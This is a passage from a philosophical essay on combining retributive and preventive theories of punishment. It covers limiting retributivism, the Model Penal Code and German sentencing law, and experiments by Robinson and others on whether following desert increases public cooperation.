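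A retributivist can reply more directly that she never believed only well-being matters. The judge who sends the harmless rapist to prison instead of his island makes one person worse off and nobody better off. Anyone who endorses that sentence has already rejected the stronger Pareto principle, and the general proof shows only that a retributivist must sometimes reject the weaker one too. If she thinks punishing a thief is worth his losing years of comfort, she may also accept that it is worth taking a penny from everybody.

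In *The Grounds of Welfare*, a review of Kaplow and Shavell's book, Coleman (2003) objects that their main argument is a tautology. If fairness means something independent of well-being, pursuing it will sometimes reduce well-being. But pursuing well-being will also sometimes mean giving up fairness, so the argument doesn't establish which we should prefer. In the town, the same arithmetic lets us say either that the deserved fine leaves each person 40 worse off or that avoiding this loss requires the state to threaten people with 400 more than they deserve.

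Kaplow and Shavell accept that the general conflict is a tautology. They reply that people don't realize how deep it goes, and that even believers in fairness will be disturbed to find themselves making everyone worse off. This is a fair point against someone who assumed she could hold both principles, because she can't unless she accepts the odd rule about pennies. But it doesn't settle which principle she should give up, and Kaplow and Shavell admit that "reason alone" does not show that it is wrong to choose laws that hurt everyone.

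Taggart adds that the general proof concerns which outcomes are better, not what anyone ought to do. It follows that a believer in fairness must choose the outcome that is worse for everyone only if we assume she is a consequentialist. A non-consequentialist might think the outcome in which the thief is punished is better and still choose the one with the extra pennies. So the proof applies most directly to people who try to combine the theories by making desert one of the goods to promote.

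People who treat desert as a limit on what the state may do can avoid the proof, but the town example still applies to them. They may agree that the town would be a better place with a fine of 500, but they still have to vote for the fine of 100. Kaplow and Shavell's version of the Pareto principle is about policies, so these people have to reject it.

This doesn't refute combined theories, since a person can consistently believe that respecting desert is worth something even when everyone has to pay for it. But she must be willing to say how much. Respecting desert costs each person in the town at most 40, or the price of the extra police if that is lower. A legislator might hire the police if they cost 5 per person, but raise the fine to 500 if they cost 35. In the first case she leaves everyone 5 worse off than they could have been, but she can coherently think this is a reasonable price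 for not threatening people with punishments they don't deserve.

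## Sentencing within a deserved range: the Model Penal Code and the German courts

In the example of the thief, stealing goods worth 100 deserved a fine of exactly 100. Hardly anyone is this precise about prison. Most people would call a week too little for burgling an occupied house and thirty years too much, but they couldn't say whether the burglar deserves 30 months or 34. In the 1970s Norval Morris, a law professor at the University of Chicago, based a theory of sentencing on this imprecision and called it limiting retributivism. On this theory, desert rules out sentences that are plainly too harsh or too lenient, and judges choose among the rest by considering how to prevent crime, reform the offender and avoid needless punishment and expense.

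### Three burglars

Suppose a certain kind of burglary deserves 2 to 4 years in prison, and Adams, Baker and Cole have each committed one. Their crimes were equally harmful and they are equally to blame. Adams is very unlikely to do it again. Baker would commit about three burglaries a year if free, and no programme has made any difference to him. Cole would commit as many as Baker, but treatment outside prison would probably stop him.

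Leaving aside the effect on other potential burglars, a judge who cared only about protecting the public at a reasonable cost would let Adams go and send Cole for treatment. She might lock Baker up for 8 years, until he was likely to have grown out of burglary. A judge who cared only about desert would give all three men between 2 and 4 years but have no reason to choose one sentence in that range over another.

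Morris's theory combines these answers. The judge imposes the sentence that would be best if desert were ignored, as long as it falls within the deserved range. If it falls below the range, she imposes the lowest deserved sentence, and if it falls above, she imposes the highest.

| Offender | Best sentence apart from desert (p) | Sentence under limiting retributivism |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | No prison | 2 years |
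| Baker | 8 years | 4 years |
| Cole | Treatment, no prison | Something as severe as 2 years in prison |

Desert adds two years to Adams's sentence and takes four off Baker's, while prevention explains why Baker's sentence is twice as long as Adams's. The wider the range of deserved sentences, the less desert affects the outcome and the more prevention does. Desert would not change any of the three men's sentences if burglary deserved anything from 0 to 20 years, and prevention would not change them if burglary deserved exactly 3 years.

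Cole's case is the most awkward, because two years in prison might deprive him of the treatment that would stop him from stealing. A judge can sometimes avoid this by measuring the sentence by its severity instead of by months in prison. A long programme with a curfew, unpaid work and strict supervision may be as hard to bear as a short prison term. But if nothing outside prison is severe enough, the lower limit requires her to imprison Cole, even if he then commits burglaries that treatment would have prevented.

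### The American Law Institute's version

The American Law Institute is a private association that drafts model laws. Its Model Penal Code of 1962 inspired legislation in 40 states. In 2017, after fifteen years of work, the institute approved a replacement for the half on sentencing, and it announced the official volume in ALI's *Model Penal Code* (2023). Reitz and Klingele (2019), who led the drafting, explain in *Model Penal Code* that the new Code follows Morris but avoids his name for the theory because many people now associate retribution with vengeance. Reitz and Klingele call the theory "utilitarianism within limits of proportionality".

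The Model Penal Code's section on purposes requires officials to keep every sentence "within a range of severity proportionate to the gravity of offenses", the harm to victims and the offender's blameworthiness. "When reasonably feasible", they should also pursue rehabilitation, deterrence, the incapacitation of dangerous offenders and other goals, "provided these goals are pursued within the boundaries of proportionality". A sentence must be "no more severe than necessary" to achieve all these purposes.

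The Code's sentencing provisions bind judges only if a state legislature enacts them. In a state that did, the upper limit of the deserved range would bind judges unusually tightly. Reitz and Klingele say that in most states a statement of purposes is "more decoration than law", but under the Code, appeal courts could reduce any sentence they considered disproportionately severe, even one a statute made mandatory. They would use their own judgment instead of deferring to the trial judge.

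The Code would also let judges send someone to prison on only two grounds: the seriousness of the offence and the need to incapacitate a dangerous offender. A judge could not imprison Cole merely to reform him. She also could not give Adams an extra year as a warning to others, because judges have no reliable information about how much crime the extra year would deter. A commission writing guidelines for the whole state, however, could consider deterrence if it had good evidence.

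The judge could give Baker more time than Adams only if she had reasonable grounds for predicting that he would offend again and also found him dangerous, a term the Code leaves courts to define. Reitz and Klingele say that the Code rejects prison for minor offenders however often they offend, so a court might decide that someone who burgles empty houses is a nuisance but not dangerous. Baker would then get the same 2 years as Adams.

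Paul Robinson (2003) expected something like this when the institute first proposed the text. In *The A.L.I.’s Proposed Distributive Principle of ‘Limiting Retributivism’*, he supported the proposal but argued that it would not give utilitarians what they hoped for. One of his reasons was that judges may rely on aims other than desert only to the extent that doing so achieves those aims, and often it doesn't. If good evidence about prevention is rare, desert and the preference for milder sentences will together settle most cases.

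### The German range theory

German judges are already bound by Section 46 of the Criminal Code, which begins, in the translation in OSCE's *Hate crime legislation in Germany*, "The guilt of the offender is the basis for sentencing." It then requires courts to consider the likely effects of the sentence on "the offender's future life in society". The penal theorist Andrew von Hirsch recalls a heated debate during the drafting about how much weight to give guilt and how much to give these effects, since the sentence that fits the gravity of a crime may not be the one that best prevents another.

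In *Zur aktuellen Diskussion über die Strafzumessung im deutschen Recht*, Kaspar (2020) calls the result a vague compromise. If guilt is only the "basis", it might be only a starting point, and the section does not say how far above or below it a court may go.

The German courts apply the *Spielraumtheorie*, or theory of leeway. Because they accept that nobody can calculate the one sentence that matches an offender's guilt, they use a range, from the mildest sentence that is already appropriate to his guilt to the harshest that is still appropriate. A court may consider prevention when it chooses a sentence within the range but may not go outside it for the sake of prevention.

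Appeal courts enforce these limits with restraint. BGH (2025), a December ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, concerned a man who kept about 89 grams of methamphetamine for sale, with various weapons within reach. The trial court gave him 2 years and 3 months for this offence, and prosecutors objected that it had wrongly treated the case as a less serious one. The Federal Court replied that sentencing is a matter for the trial court. It intervenes only if the trial court's reasoning is flawed, the trial court pursues an improper purpose, or the sentence departs, upwards or downwards, from just requital for guilt. It accepted that another court might have judged the case more serious, but held that this sentence was not yet too low. In April 2026, the Federal Court was still deciding sentencing appeals under section 46(1) (BGH, 2026).

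Section 46 of the German Criminal Code binds all German judges but leaves them a great deal of freedom. The Model Penal Code has legal force only in states that enact it, where it would leave judges much less freedom.

### Who decides what a burglar deserves

Byas doubted that people who want desert to restrain legislators can say what anyone deserves, and the same doubt applies to ranges. A judge has to know roughly what Baker deserves for his burglary before she considers how to prevent further burglaries. If she first decides that he should serve 6 years, and then reports that such burglars deserve between 3 and 6, desert hasn't limited his sentence.

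German law offers little protection against this. Kaspar points out that the statutory penalties for manslaughter run from one year to life, and that judges have no rule for where in such a range to begin. They regard whatever sentence they impose as, by definition, appropriate to the offender's guilt.

The US Constitution sets an even looser limit. Outside cases involving juveniles or the death penalty, the Supreme Court asks whether a sentence is "grossly disproportionate". Almost no sentence fails this test, so desert barely limits punishment under it. Reitz and Klingele mention that the Court upheld a sentence of life without parole for a first drug offence involving a large amount of cocaine.

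The Code responds by dividing the job among several institutions. A permanent commission sets presumptive sentences in guidelines, trial judges may depart from them for substantial reasons, and appeal courts have the final say on proportionality. Reitz and Klingele argue that the law can settle who decides even when people disagree about the right answer. They are right, and a series of appeal decisions might produce a narrower range for burglary than philosophers will. But settling who decides does not show that the decision is correct. A retributivist who thinks that burglars deserve at most one year will believe that the other three years of Baker's sentence are unjust, even if an appeal court upholds them.

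### Equal guilt and unequal sentences

Baker serves twice as long as Adams for an equally serious crime. Whether Baker has grounds to complain depends partly on why there is a range of deserved sentences.

Perhaps burglary deserves an exact sentence, say 3 years, that judges can't identify. Baker would then get a year too much and Adams a year too little, though nobody could prove it. The limits would guarantee only that no sentence is clearly undeserved, which is less than most retributivists want.

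Or perhaps every sentence between 2 and 4 years fits the crime equally well, in which case neither man gets anything he doesn't deserve. Still, desert may be more precise when we compare people than when we consider them one at a time. An examiner may be unsure whether an essay deserves a mark of 62 or 66, but she shouldn't give 62 to one essay and 66 to another that is just as good. If sentences express how seriously the state takes a wrong, Baker's sentence implies that his burglary was worse than Adams's, and it wasn't. Someone who accepts Morris's theory has to say that this kind of inequality matters less than the burglaries it prevents. That seems reasonable, but it means giving up part of what many retributivists mean by justice.

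Yost (2021) argues for more lenient sentences whichever explanation of the range is right. He relies on the principle that the state may choose only the least invasive way to achieve its legitimate aim. If the aim is to give burglars what they deserve and any sentence from 2 to 4 years does so, all three men should get 2 years. Baker should get more only if preventing his future burglaries is also a legitimate aim of his sentence and 2 years isn't enough to achieve it.

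A court can state the reason for Baker's extra time and his lawyer can dispute it, but many differences between sentences have no such reason. Kaspar cites research in which German judges who favoured retribution or deterrence were harsher in fictitious cases than those who favoured rehabilitation. Actual sentences are markedly heavier in Bavaria than in other, mostly northern, states, and several studies have found regional differences even after controlling for the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record. Kaspar says nobody could justify claiming that the same act involves more guilt in Bavaria than in Hamburg. He wants to remove such differences by lowering the heavier sentences, because German constitutional law requires the state to use the mildest of equally suitable means.

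He also reports that German judges concentrate on a few measurable facts, such as the amount of harm and the number of previous convictions, and pay little attention to what would prevent a particular offender from reoffending. If so, local custom has much of the influence over the choice of sentence within the deserved range that Morris's theory gives to prevention.

### When the risk calls for 8 years

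Under limiting retributivism, Baker is released after 4 years. If the forecast is right, he will commit 12 burglaries in the next 4 years that an 8-year sentence would have prevented. Anyone who accepts the upper limit has to accept these burglaries, just as someone who kept to the deserved fine in Goldman's paradox had to accept thefts. According to Reitz and Klingele, proportionality under the Code also caps a sentence even when the prediction of further crime is highly credible.

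A state can protect the public for longer without lengthening the punishment. German law has a separate category of purely preventive measures, though Kaspar worries that judges blur the line between these and punishment when they give too much weight to an offender's attitudes or previous convictions. A state with such measures could in principle punish Baker for 4 years and then detain him for another 4 as a precaution. This respects the limit on punishment, but the second period needs its own justification, because Baker may find it hard to distinguish from the first. Calling it something other than punishment doesn't justify it, as Hart said about Quinton's definition.

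In *Retribution*, the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy allows the state to exceed the limit in grave cases. He thinks that American prisons treat people far worse than anyone deserves, but he would not release the most violent prisoners for that reason. He insists that a state that punishes people more than they deserve to protect the public has chosen the lesser of two evils and violated an important principle. On this view, an 8-year sentence would wrong Baker even if it were the right choice. Twelve burglaries seem much less grave than the cases Murphy has in mind, though a forecast of twelve killings might be grave enough.

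### A limit without a reason

Negative retributivists accept Morris's upper limit but not his lower one, so they face the puzzle about deserving punishment up to a limit, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a dilemma. If Baker deserves up to 4 years, there seems to be a reason to give him 4. A negative retributivist who accepts this reason becomes a positive retributivist, but one who denies it no longer seems to be talking about desert.

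The negative retributivist could say that 4 years is merely not undeserved. Perhaps the state may imprison Baker for up to 4 years without having any reason to do so, just as a guest may take up to three slices of cake without having any reason to take three. But the guest's limit comes from the host's permission, not from what the guest deserves, so the negative retributivist still has to explain what gives the state permission to imprison Baker.

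Morris's own theory avoids the dilemma because it has a lower limit. If every sentence from 2 to 4 years gives Baker what he deserves, desert is a reason to impose one of them but not a reason to prefer 4 years to 2. The theory is consistent, but it requires Adams to serve 2 years because he deserves them, even though they prevent nothing, which a negative retributivist cannot accept.

Reitz and Klingele accept, on behalf of the Code, that proportionality can sometimes justify punishment by itself, and that for some very serious crimes anything less than a long prison term would be too lenient. So despite its emphasis on restraint, the Code goes further than negative retributivism. It also goes further than Hart, who answered separate questions about the system and the people it punishes but never counted the suffering of the guilty as a benefit.

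### Forfeiting rights instead

Someone who wants only the upper limit can base it on rights instead of desert. On this view, a burglar forfeits part of his right to liberty, so the state does not wrong him by imprisoning him for up to 4 years, but it has a reason to imprison him only if this will do some good. Adams goes free and Baker serves 4 years. These outcomes are consistent because losing a right against a certain treatment does not give anyone a reason to impose it.

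It is hard to explain why an offender forfeits 4 years of liberty and not 1 or 20. Goldman's answer is that offenders forfeit rights equivalent to those they violate. This works tolerably well for stolen money, but a burglar's victim has lost a television and her feeling of safety at home, and it is unclear how many months of liberty these are equivalent to. The principle also fits failed crimes poorly, because a gunman who shoots at a sleeping stranger and misses deserves a serious punishment even though he has taken almost nothing from his victim.

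Suppose instead that an offender forfeits whatever liberty the state must take from him to protect other people. Baker then forfeits 8 years and Adams forfeits nothing, although they did the same thing. The limit would depend on how dangerous an offender is, not on how serious his crime was, so it would no longer be a requirement of proportionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that limits not based on desert may be quite different from those implicit in the idea of deserved punishment.

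Its entry on legal punishment also raises a political worry. If offenders forfeit the rights of citizens, the state may be too quick to treat them as outsiders, for example by denying prisoners the vote. A defender of forfeiture could answer that Baker loses only one right for a limited time, but that answer requires a theory of how much he loses.

### Two pictures of the offender

Richard Lippke objects that the retributive and preventive parts of mixed theories assume different pictures of the offender. A judge who blames Baker has to think of him as someone who could have chosen not to commit the crime. If she also holds him longer because of what he is likely to do next, she seems to treat him more like a hazard whose behaviour she can forecast from his age, record and habits.

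These pictures are not strictly inconsistent. We can confidently predict that an honest colleague will return a lost wallet without concluding that she can't help it. But the same fact can affect blame and risk in opposite ways. Suppose that Cole steals to pay for heroin. His addiction makes him more likely to steal again, but it may also make him less blameworthy than the example assumed. Being young can have both effects too. A judge who counts the addiction when she assesses risk but not when she assesses blame has combined the theories badly. She can instead count it in both assessments, perhaps lowering Cole's range to between 1 and 3 years before she considers how to prevent his next burglary.

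The British philosopher Antony Duff is among those who think that even a properly limited system still uses offenders as means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of this objection, we respect a responsible person by trying to change his conduct only through good reasons that he can accept for himself. Incapacitation takes the choice away from Baker, and a programme of reform may treat Cole as an object for experts to repair. Deterrence, which Hegel complained treats a man like a dog, does give people a reason to obey the law, but the wrong kind, because it threatens them instead of appealing to what makes burglary wrong.

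Defenders of mixed theories reply that Kant condemned using people *merely* as means, and that a state does not do this if it punishes only the guilty and keeps their punishment proportionate. Zachary Hoskins adds that the state makes a moral appeal as well as a threat, because it tells people through statutes, trials and convictions that burglary is wrong. The threat matters mainly to people the appeal does not move. This defends deterrence well, but it does less to justify Baker's third and fourth years, which are meant to keep him away from other people's houses whether or not he changes his mind. Cole's treatment is easier to defend if he agrees to it and takes an active part, since he is then changing his own conduct.

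Murphy suggests imagining what a person of conscience could say to an offender's face. He thinks such a person could not tell an offender that the state is punishing him for the good of society whether or not he deserves it. A judge who follows Morris can instead tell Baker that his burglary deserves between 2 and 4 years, and that he is getting 4 because he would otherwise soon break into someone else's house. That seems defensible, although Baker may fairly ask why he should serve two extra years for burglaries he has not yet decided to commit.

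## Robinson and Darley's experiments: whether following desert reduces crime

Keeping Baker's sentence within the deserved range left him free to commit twelve burglaries that a longer sentence would have prevented. Paul Robinson, the law professor who supported the new Model Penal Code, thinks that respecting desert usually allows much less crime than Baker's case suggests, and may even reduce it. He argues that people obey and assist a legal system they think is just, so a state that punishes offenders as the public thinks they deserve may prevent more crime than one that aims at deterrence directly. He developed the idea with the psychologist John Darley, and they named it in their article *The Utility of Desert* (1997). If they are right, a retributivist and a utilitarian could disagree about why we should punish and still write much the same criminal code.

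### How deserved punishment might prevent crime

Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig (2010), in *The Disutility of Injustice*, describe several ways that following desert could reduce crime. The stigma of a conviction costs the state almost nothing and deters some people more than prison does, but only if their neighbours trust the courts to condemn people who deserve it. Courts and police also depend on witnesses who come forward and jurors who follow their instructions. In unclear cases, people may rely on the law to judge what is wrong. Someone who sees no harm in an illegal tax manoeuvre may still avoid it if he believes the law forbids only what is wrong.

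The fine of 500 that deterred the thief could stop working if people thought it undeserved. Suppose they find the fine outrageous and stop reporting thefts, so the police catch only one thief in ten instead of one in five. The expected fine falls from 100 to 50, which is less than the 60 he gains, so it no longer deters him.

The deserved fine of 100 does no better by itself, however, because it deters thieves only if the police catch over three times as many, and trust in the courts is unlikely to help them catch that many. The deserved fine works only if most people refrain from stealing because they think it is wrong. It works better than the fine of 500 only if undeserved punishments also weaken that belief or people's willingness to act on it. Robinson and his colleagues have tried to test these psychological claims.

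### Whether people sentence by desert

Undeserved sentences are unlikely to alienate people who don't care about desert. In *Why Do We Punish?*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) investigated what people care about when they choose punishments for typical wrongs. In their first study, the punishments 336 people chose depended heavily on how serious the wrong was, but not on how common the offence was or how likely offenders were to get caught, which a utilitarian would consider in the case of the thief. A second study, with 329 people, supported the same account. In a third, with 351, people expressed a strong preference for deterrence as a theory but seemed to choose sentences entirely by desert.

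The same researchers had already compared desert with the aim of keeping dangerous people locked up. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000) describes two experiments in which people gave longer sentences for more serious offences but didn't give longer ones to offenders who were likely to reoffend. The participants would presumably have given Adams and Baker the same sentence.

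Carlsmith (2008), in *On Justifying Punishment*, found a similar gap in two nationally representative samples. People supported laws designed to deter but rejected the results of those laws. Such a voter might favour heavier fines for crimes that are hard to detect, then be appalled when a court fines someone 500 for a theft of 100. A legislature that wants to follow public opinion therefore has to choose between people's support for deterrent laws and their objections to the results.

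Robinson and the psychologist Robert Kurzban reported in 2007 that people also agree closely about which crimes are worse. They wrote 24 short stories about a man called John. In one he takes two pies home from an all-you-can-eat buffet, and in another he tortures and kills a child. Nearly everyone ranked the stories in the same order.

But the stories gave only John's conduct and state of mind, and the question was how much punishment he deserved. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013), in *Putting Desert in Its Place*, suspected that people would consider other things if they had the chance. They gave 530 people six pairs of the stories and asked who should get the heavier punishment in each pair. About half the participants also read some facts about John's risk of reoffending or his efforts to reform. Among those who didn't, 25% wanted to punish the theft of a drill more than the theft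 of a microwave, compared with 81% of those who learned that the drill thief had served time for a similar theft. The added facts reversed the majority's ranking in three of the six pairs, but made little difference to the ranking of killings.

This shows that people's rankings depend on more than the crime itself, but it doesn't quite show that they depend on more than desert. Some retributivists think a repeat offender is more to blame, and some people may think remorse reduces what a thief deserves. Bonicalzi and De Caro, in *In Medio Stat Virtus*, report that more recent research finds people have a strong retributive motive but usually mix it with concern for the future. That seems the most likely reading of all these results.

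### How people react to unjust sentences

Robinson and colleagues tested whether injustice makes people less cooperative. They asked 59 people how they would behave in eight situations, then showed them seven real cases. In one, a court gave fifty years to a nineteen-year-old who had sex with a girl he reasonably believed was eighteen. In another, someone got eight years for importing seafood in plastic containers instead of cardboard ones. In a third, a serial rapist escaped prison because his father was a diplomat. Participants chose their own sentence for each case, learned the real one, and worked out the difference. They then answered the eight questions again, imagining that they lived under a single legal system that had produced all seven results.

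The team ran a second experiment in which everyone answered only once, because people who answer the same questions twice may guess that the researchers expect a change. Of 207 new participants, 108 read the seven unjust cases, and the other 99 read cases with sentences close to those most people think are right. The table gives the average answers to six of the eight questions, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

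| Statement | First experiment: before | First experiment: after | Second experiment: fair sentences | Second experiment: unjust sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with a life sentence must have done something heinous | 6.46 | 5.14 | 6.59 | 5.35 |
| If the law bans false online comments, posting them is wrong | 6.14 | 5.76 | 5.38 | 5.59 |
| I would report someone who took an arrowhead from a historic site | 5.93 | 5.14 | 5.65 | 4.95 |
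| I would take a gun I found to the police | 6.66 | 5.56 | 5.40 | 4.32 |
| I would report a neighbour who keeps too many dogs | 5.15 | 4.59 | 4.75 | 4.43 |
| I would contact a petrol station I had forgotten to pay | 7.05 | 5.69 | 6.63 | 5.63 |

In the first experiment every average fell, although the change for online comments was only marginally significant. In the second, six of the eight differences were statistically significant, all but those for the comments and the dogs. The pattern is fairly consistent, but a little less so than the table suggests, because the first experiment included four other questions on similar matters, and the answers to those didn't change. The article mentions them only in a footnote.

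It is also unclear why the answers changed. Someone who has just learned that courts impose eight years for using the wrong packaging may not want to tell anyone that he drove off without paying for petrol. He might respect the law as much as before but be afraid of it. Robinson and his co-authors acknowledge this possibility and add that a frighteningly arbitrary system might even discourage some crimes, though few people would want to live under it.

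One experiment recorded what people did as well as what they said. In *Moral spillovers*, Mullen and Nadler (2008) had students read about the trial of a doctor accused of performing an illegal late-term abortion. Some read that the jury convicted him and others that it acquitted him. The researchers had secretly numbered the pens they handed out, and students with strong pro-choice views who read about a conviction were considerably more likely to keep theirs. Keeping a pen is real misconduct, but it is much less serious than burglary, and the students may have been angry with the experimenters' article rather than the law.

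Robinson's team also analysed a national telephone survey from 2000. Among 141 people whose households included a recent juror or witness in a criminal case, those who thought local courts handled such cases well were more willing to use the courts again. The correlation was 0.28, so one answer accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein point out that people who praise the courts may be thinking of how politely and impartially judges treat everyone rather than whether sentences are deserved. The psychologist Tom Tyler, whose research Robinson originally relied on, has since written that the law's legitimacy depends more on just procedures than on the fairness of particular decisions.

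### Experiments that found no effect

Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein tried to produce the effect with less extraordinary cases. They gave 236 people six of the stories about John and told each group what sentences he had received. One group saw sentences close to the average chosen by earlier participants. Another saw sentences that were much too harsh or too lenient, such as ten years for stealing a T-shirt. A third saw the same sentences along with facts that made them useless for prevention too. For example, John got ten years after he had apologized and paid for the shirt.

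The groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to break minor laws or to cooperate with the authorities. The researchers thought the sentences might not have been bad enough, so they repeated the experiment with 289 people and raised the T-shirt thief's sentence to twenty years. On a 100-point scale of willingness to break the law, the average was 21.2 after fair sentences, 19.5 after undeserved ones and 17.6 after sentences that were both undeserved and useless. These differences were not statistically significant either, and they were in the opposite direction to what Robinson would predict. In the last group, the people who disagreed most with John's sentences were the least willing to commit crimes, perhaps because they wondered what such a court would do to them.

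A further study suggests that indignation fades. Law students read newspaper stories about unfair laws or about a man who escaped punishment, then answered questions about their willingness to break the law. Those who answered immediately were slightly more willing than students who had read nothing, with averages of 38.8 and 37.9 for the two kinds of story, against 35.2. The difference had disappeared among those who answered seven to ten days later.

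Robinson can reasonably reply that his claim is about systems that regularly do injustice. Reading one story in a classroom is different from living for years in a neighbourhood where everyone knows somebody who was given an absurd sentence. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein accept that their study doesn't test this. Their invented sentences were also less shocking than the real ones Robinson's team used, so both sets of results may be right. Gross injustice may make people less cooperative while ordinary departures from desert do not. If so, a utilitarian has a reason to avoid fifty-year sentences for honest mistakes, but little reason to worry about whether Baker gets 4 years or 5.

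None of these experiments measured crime rates or compared a system that follows desert with one that aims at prevention. Such a comparison might well favour prevention in some cases. Multisystemic therapy, an intensive four-to-six-month programme for violent teenagers who stay in the community, reduces repeat violence more than prison does. If the public thinks these teenagers deserve years in custody, a state that follows public opinion will give up the method that better reduces repeat violence.

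A state that explains its treatment programmes may be able to depart considerably from people's first reactions without outraging them, because people's views change when they learn what works. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein asked the same 530 people to sentence four repeat offenders, and told half of the participants about effective treatment programmes. The average time in custody for a violent juvenile was 5.4 years without this information and 3.7 years with it. For a drunk driver, the averages were 4.9 and 2.4 years. Even the shorter averages were much longer than the treatments, so people hadn't stopped caring about desert.

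In a later reply to critics, Robinson and Holcomb admit that following the community's views has weaknesses, but argue that every alternative has greater ones. That may be true of a system that frightens people with enormous sentences, but it is less obviously true of a moderate one that uses treatment where it works and avoids sentences most people would find disgraceful.

### What people deserve and what the public thinks they deserve

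Even if Robinson is right about cooperation, that cooperation depends on what the public believes offenders deserve, while a retributivist cares about what they actually deserve. Robinson distinguishes the two, calling the first empirical desert and the second deontological desert. But he suggests that surveys may be the best practical guide to deontological desert, since philosophers disagree with each other and have their own biases.

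Following the public's views of desert is sensible where nearly everybody agrees, for example that robbery is worse than shoplifting. Those views are less helpful in setting the length of a sentence. When Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein asked people for specific punishments for a robbery with a beating, about 95% of the answers fell between no punishment and 13 years. Robinson thinks that once a society has chosen its maximum penalty, the agreed ranking of crimes will largely settle the other sentences. But a robbery victim is likely to judge the courts by the sentence the robber gets, not by whether it falls between the usual sentences for burglary and murder.

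Opinions about desert also depend on what people have been told. In a study by Julian Roberts and Anthony Doob, which Robinson and his co-authors discuss, some people read a newspaper report of a case and others read a summary of the court documents. Of the newspaper readers, 63% thought the sentence too lenient. Of those who read the summary, 19% thought it too lenient and 52% thought it too harsh. The offender deserved the same punishment whichever account people read. Robinson would follow the better-informed group, and so would most retributivists. But most citizens get their information from the news, so a court that gave the sentence informed people prefer could still lose the trust of everyone else.

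The public can be badly wrong about what offenders deserve. The legal scholar Youngjae Lee objects that cruelty, sadism and racial hatred can contribute to the desire to punish. Suppose most people in a country think that members of a minority deserve twice the usual sentence for theft. Giving them that sentence might increase the majority's trust in the courts and its willingness to help the police. The minority would presumably become less trusting and less willing to help, but if it were small enough, trust and cooperation could still increase overall. The utility of following public opinion would then be a reason against giving these thieves what they deserve. Robinson agrees that true desert should sometimes override public opinion, but according to Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein, he gives no method for deciding when.

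### Counting the pleasure people take in punishment

People may also enjoy seeing an offender get what they think he deserves, whether or not it makes them more law-abiding. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell count this satisfaction as part of well-being, and Kaplow and Shavell's broad notion of well-being also allows for it. This seems an easy way to reconcile the theories, because a utilitarian can give weight to retribution by counting the taste for justice like any other taste, without treating desert as a separate good.

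The trouble is that the weight then depends on how many people get satisfaction from the punishment and how much they get, even when the crime is the same. Suppose an extra year in prison reduces the combined well-being of a burglar, his family and the taxpayers by 1,000 units and prevents no crime. If 10,000 people in his town each gain 0.01 units of satisfaction from it, the total gain is 100 and the year isn't worth imposing. If a national newspaper reports the case and ten million people each gain the same amount, the total is 100,000 and the judge should add the year. He should also add it if only the townspeople have heard of the burglar but they are vengeful enough to gain 0.2 units each, for a total of 2,000.

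A defender of this approach might say that people enjoy only punishments they think fair, so a sentence that was too long would disgust them. That sets a limit, but the limit again depends on what the public believes, and a vengeful public believes that long sentences are fair.

Another problem is that if public satisfaction is what counts, a false conviction is as good as a true one until somebody finds out. The mob that wants a culprit will be just as satisfied with an innocent man as with a guilty one, provided it thinks he did it, and television viewers would have been just as satisfied with the faked footage of the rapist in prison.

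One reply is that people are better off when they get what they want, not merely when they feel satisfied. Most people want the guilty man to suffer, and framing someone else doesn't give them that, even if they never learn the truth, so the false conviction doesn't count as a benefit to them. But this reply doesn't help with the vengeful public, which gets the longer sentence it wants when the judge imposes it.

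Robinson's argument is open to the same worry about deception, since trust in the courts also depends on what people believe. Robinson and colleagues consider the objection that bad reporting might protect a legal system's undeserved good reputation. They answer that injustice makes news, and that even one case can do great damage if it shows that the system does injustice on purpose. This is plausible in a country with a free press, but a government that controls the newspapers can keep people's trust more easily by publishing favorable stories about the courts than by giving offenders the punishments they deserve.

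### Levy's defence of revenge

The law professor Ken Levy takes a more favourable view of the desire for revenge in *Why Retributivism Needs Consequentialism*. He begins with Michelle Knight, whom Ariel Castro kidnapped in 2002 and imprisoned, raped and tortured for eleven years. When the court sentenced Castro to life in prison, she told him that his hell was just beginning. Levy observes that most of us condemn revenge in general but would never condemn her. He thinks that vengeful anger at serious crimes shows how deeply we value the victims, and that it does and should help to motivate criminal punishment.

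Levy thinks retributivism is only partly correct, because it leaves unclear why retributivists insist on making people suffer. Part of his answer is that we want revenge and that the state does something worthwhile when it satisfies that desire. Since satisfying a desire is a good consequence, he thinks revenge can bring retributivism and consequentialism together.

This proposal has an advantage over simply adding up satisfaction. Levy defends revenge only against people who have culpably harmed others, so the proposal does not justify killing an innocent man to satisfy a mob. But if only the guilty may be targets of revenge, then desert determines whom to punish, and revenge is an added benefit of punishing them. The result resembles the division between Hart's separate questions, with satisfying victims alongside crime prevention among the aims of the system.

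It also makes the reason to punish depend on the victim's character. Levy contrasts Knight with Nelson Mandela, who spent sixteen more years in captivity than she did and never spoke so vengefully of his captors. Suppose two men commit equally terrible kidnappings, and one victim longs for revenge while the other has forgiven her kidnapper. Punishing the first man would bring more satisfaction, but he doesn't deserve more punishment than the second.

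Levy could reply that vengeance matters because it expresses respect for victims, and that the state owes this respect to both women. That view seems better, but it has less to do with satisfying anyone's desires. It is close to Leora Dahan Katz's duty to respond to wrongs, and is no easier for a consequentialist to adopt.

### What agreement in practice would prove

Bonicalzi and De Caro think that the two theories often agree in practice but not in principle, and they illustrate this with a story. A wise old man has made a small island so peaceful that its only policeman is bored. The policeman reopens the last unsolved case, a sailor's murder fifty years earlier, and a DNA test shows that the old man did it. He confesses at once. He killed the sailor in a drunken quarrel, has been sorry ever since, and is willing to accept punishment. Nobody on the island needs protection from him, and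 there are no would-be murderers to deter.

A positive retributivist has a reason to punish the old man, and a utilitarian apparently has none. When Bonicalzi and De Caro tell their students the story, opinion divides roughly in half. If the islanders divide the same way, Robinson's approach helps the judge very little, since half of them will think her unjust whatever she does. If they all believed the old man deserved prison, she would have a utilitarian reason to send him there. If he then changed their minds with a moving speech, she would lose that reason, although he would be as guilty as before.

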